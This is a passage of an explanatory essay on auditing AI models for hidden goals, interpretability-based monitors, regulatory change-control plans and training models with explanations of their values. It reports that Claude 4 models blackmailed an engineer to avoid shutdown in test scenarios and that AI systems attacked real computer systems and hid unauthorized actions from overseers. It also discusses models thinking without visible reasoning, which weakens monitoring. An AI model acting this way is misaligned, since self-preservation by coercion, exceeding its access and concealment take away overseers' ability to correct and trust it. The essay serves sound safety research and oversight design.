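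Some of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench aren't goals in any useful sense. A model that invents citations about AI safety may just have a bad habit. Other behaviours, such as steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached, are much closer to goals. The scores therefore measure how well auditors find hidden behaviour of any kind, which someone who holds the calibration view would also want to know.

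The newest audit of the Marks model used the tool that turns internal activity into text. With this tool, AI auditors could find the model's objective without access to the training data, which they had needed in earlier work. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the texts for that answer and found that they labelled the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. Auditors that could search all the training data did worse than those that could search only the text from the first stage of training. The auditors with all the data assumed that the fault must come from the later training and mostly looked there.

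The tool has serious limits. Its output includes false details, so auditors look for recurring themes instead of trusting any single statement. It writes about 500 tokens for each snapshot, which makes it impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. It worked on this model at one depth in the network but not at a later one. The Marks model was also trained on documents that stated its objective. A model that developed a goal from reward alone might have no such description for the tool to detect.

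Nobody can yet determine a large network's goals from its weights, and the leading teams no longer make fully explaining networks their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced this change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate a network's internal activity into text, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

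Lindsey also argues that this is urgent, because auditors have relied on reading what models write while they reason, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

An auditor looking for a hidden aim may report one in a system that has none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) gave a language model a few answers from another model and asked it to describe that model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. When the answers came from an unmodified model, the auditing model correctly concluded that there was no quirk in only 8% to 53% of draws, depending on the prompt.

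Suppose that 50 of 1,000 systems have a hidden aim and an auditor flags all 50. Even if the auditor cleared 53% of the other 950, it would flag about 447 by mistake, so only about one in ten flagged systems would have a hidden aim. A thorough audit would investigate each flagged system and clear many of them, but this takes more work. People who audit for goals should therefore include some ordinary systems among their targets and report how often they flag those systems by mistake.

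### Retuning within limits

One US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) procedure for correcting or updating medical devices fits the calibration view closely. A maker can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application for a new device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application, as long as the device's intended use stays the same.

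For example, a company that sells a program for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. It could promise to release a new version only if that version still finds at least 90% of cases and gives no more false alarms than before. The regulator would then review the method once, the company could fix problems in weeks, and patients wouldn't have to rely on an outdated program.

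A change control plan assumes that the measurements it lists will detect the effects of a change made for one purpose. This is plausible for the X-ray program, because it only labels X-rays. A similar plan for a chatbot would need much broader measurements. No coding test would have caught the broad misalignment that followed fine-tuning on insecure code. If the company's view of training is wrong, a change control plan could authorize a harmful change even if the company follows every required step.

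### Explaining the reasons

Chatbot developers also try to correct a model by teaching it what they want and why. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave and whose instructions take priority. People can read both documents as statements of intended purpose, which engineers would want for any product. When developers use them as training material, they treat the model as something that can learn from explanations, which a thermostat cannot do.

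*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) measured how much the reasons matter. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in invented scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To correct this, the researchers first wrote thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

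Next they gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and removed these instructions from the transcripts before training. The assistant still did nothing wrong in any transcript, but it now discussed its values and explained its choice more often. After training on these responses, the rate was about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

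| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct on three tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 15% |
| Good behaviour with better reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times the data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, rewritten to fit the constitution | About 1% |
| The same advice without the rewriting | 19% |

In the advice data, a user has an ethical problem and the assistant only gives advice, so the examples are quite unlike the tests, in which the AI itself could do something wrong. Yet three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

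These results don't show that the reasons alone made the difference. Responses with better reasoning may also have been better in other ways, and the rewriting step changed both the assistant's advice and its explanation. But the difference between 15% and 3% is hard to explain if training only copies behaviour, because the assistant behaved acceptably in both sets. There was a similar effect with bad outputs in the insecure-code experiments, where training on the same code did much less harm when the user had asked for it for teaching.

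The results also show that training on scenarios like the tests reduced misconduct on those tests but not on other audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In terms of the earlier calculation, the training improved behavior in the part of the range that the tests covered, but made the tests a poor guide to behavior in the rest.

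Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on the constitution more directly, using documents that discussed it and fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They reasoned that if a model had a clearer picture of Claude's character, training it on some of that character's traits would bring out the others. Marks and colleagues had shown the same effect in a model with a much worse character. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining*, also from May 2026, reports on a related method, in which first training a model to understand its specification improves how it generalizes from later alignment training.

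A model might learn to recite its constitution but ignore it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered more of the document also did better on the blackmail test, so they had apparently learned more than the words. But the models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The benefits also lasted through a round of reinforcement learning, though this was an easy test because the training rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

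In this work, explaining the reasons helped, but so did ordinary widening of the training data. The researchers traced much of the original misconduct to a gap of the kind the calibration view would predict. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to existing training examples, the model improved faster on the tests, even though none of those examples required a tool.

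Explaining reasons to a model takes more work than it may seem, because somebody has to write the reasons down, turn them into good training examples and check what the model learned from the examples. If a chatbot turns out to be only an instrument, most of this work still improves its answers. The greater risk is that developers will take a model's well-phrased explanation of why blackmail is wrong as proof that it won't blackmail anyone.

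### What an overseer can get wrong

Oversight continues after testing and correction end. Someone overseeing an instrument checks whether its outputs stay within limits, while someone overseeing an agent also has to ask what a series of acceptable outputs might be leading to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) includes both kinds of oversight in its account of monitoring, which should detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies.

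Treating an agent as an instrument is dangerous mainly because people will then check it as if it couldn't work against them. A scale that reads two grams too high will show an inspector the same error. But Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A company can't protect itself against this by relying on the system's own account of its work. The company needs records that the system can't alter and limits on what the system can access.

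Treating an instrument as an agent usually does less harm, but it wastes money and can mislead an investigation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool produced texts suggesting that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers traced this to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. If they had stopped at blaming the model's strange belief, they might have missed a human error that could be fixed.

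The description of the model's "belief" was still useful, because it led the researchers to the data. Such a description becomes a problem when it replaces a causal explanation. If the inquiry stops at "the robot wanted to go east", nobody changes the aisles, and the next robot will be trained in the same ones.

### Which systems need which treatment

A company doesn't have to settle whether its system has goals before deciding how to treat it. It can compare the costs of being wrong. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and catches a hidden aim 58% of the time, which was the best result in AuditBench. If catching the aim prevents the loss, the audit pays for itself when

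probability of a hidden aim × 0.58 × loss > $50,000

For a coding agent that could do $10 million of damage, a probability of just under 0.9% is enough to justify an audit. For a warehouse robot whose worst likely failure costs $100,000, the probability would have to be above 86%. This calculation leaves out false alarms, and a detection rate from models with implanted faults may not hold for faults that arise naturally. Still, it explains why one company can reasonably audit for goals it thinks unlikely, while another skips the audit and tests its robot in a building with a west dock.

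Access and stakes matter more here than how intelligent a system seems. AISI notes that the potential harm grows with both. It also matters whether people can list the conditions of use, because the calibration view's methods depend on that list. A system that can find another route when someone blocks the usual one can get around a simple safeguard, so that ability matters too. A history of reinforcement learning on long and varied tasks and any sign that the system can recognize a test are further reasons for suspicion.

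| System | Can people list the conditions? | Can it find new routes? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier | Mostly | No | Defined conditions of use, planned retuning and a doctor's check |
| Warehouse robot | Mostly | Around obstacles | The same engineering approach, plus trials that separate rival goals |
| Chatbot without tools | No | Only through what it persuades users to do | Broad tests of conduct after every change, and training that explains reasons |
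| Coding agent with access to servers | No | Yes | Audits for hidden aims, restricted access and independent records |

The classifier may have the highest stakes of the first three, since a missed case of pneumonia can kill someone. That risk justifies very careful testing, but it is not a reason to search the network for hidden goals.

A system can also move from one row to another without any change to its weights. A language model that answers customers' questions on Monday may be given the password to the company's servers on Tuesday. Claude 4's safety training worked well enough in conversation but didn't carry over reliably once the model could act. A company that gives a model new tools should therefore test it again as if it were a different system.
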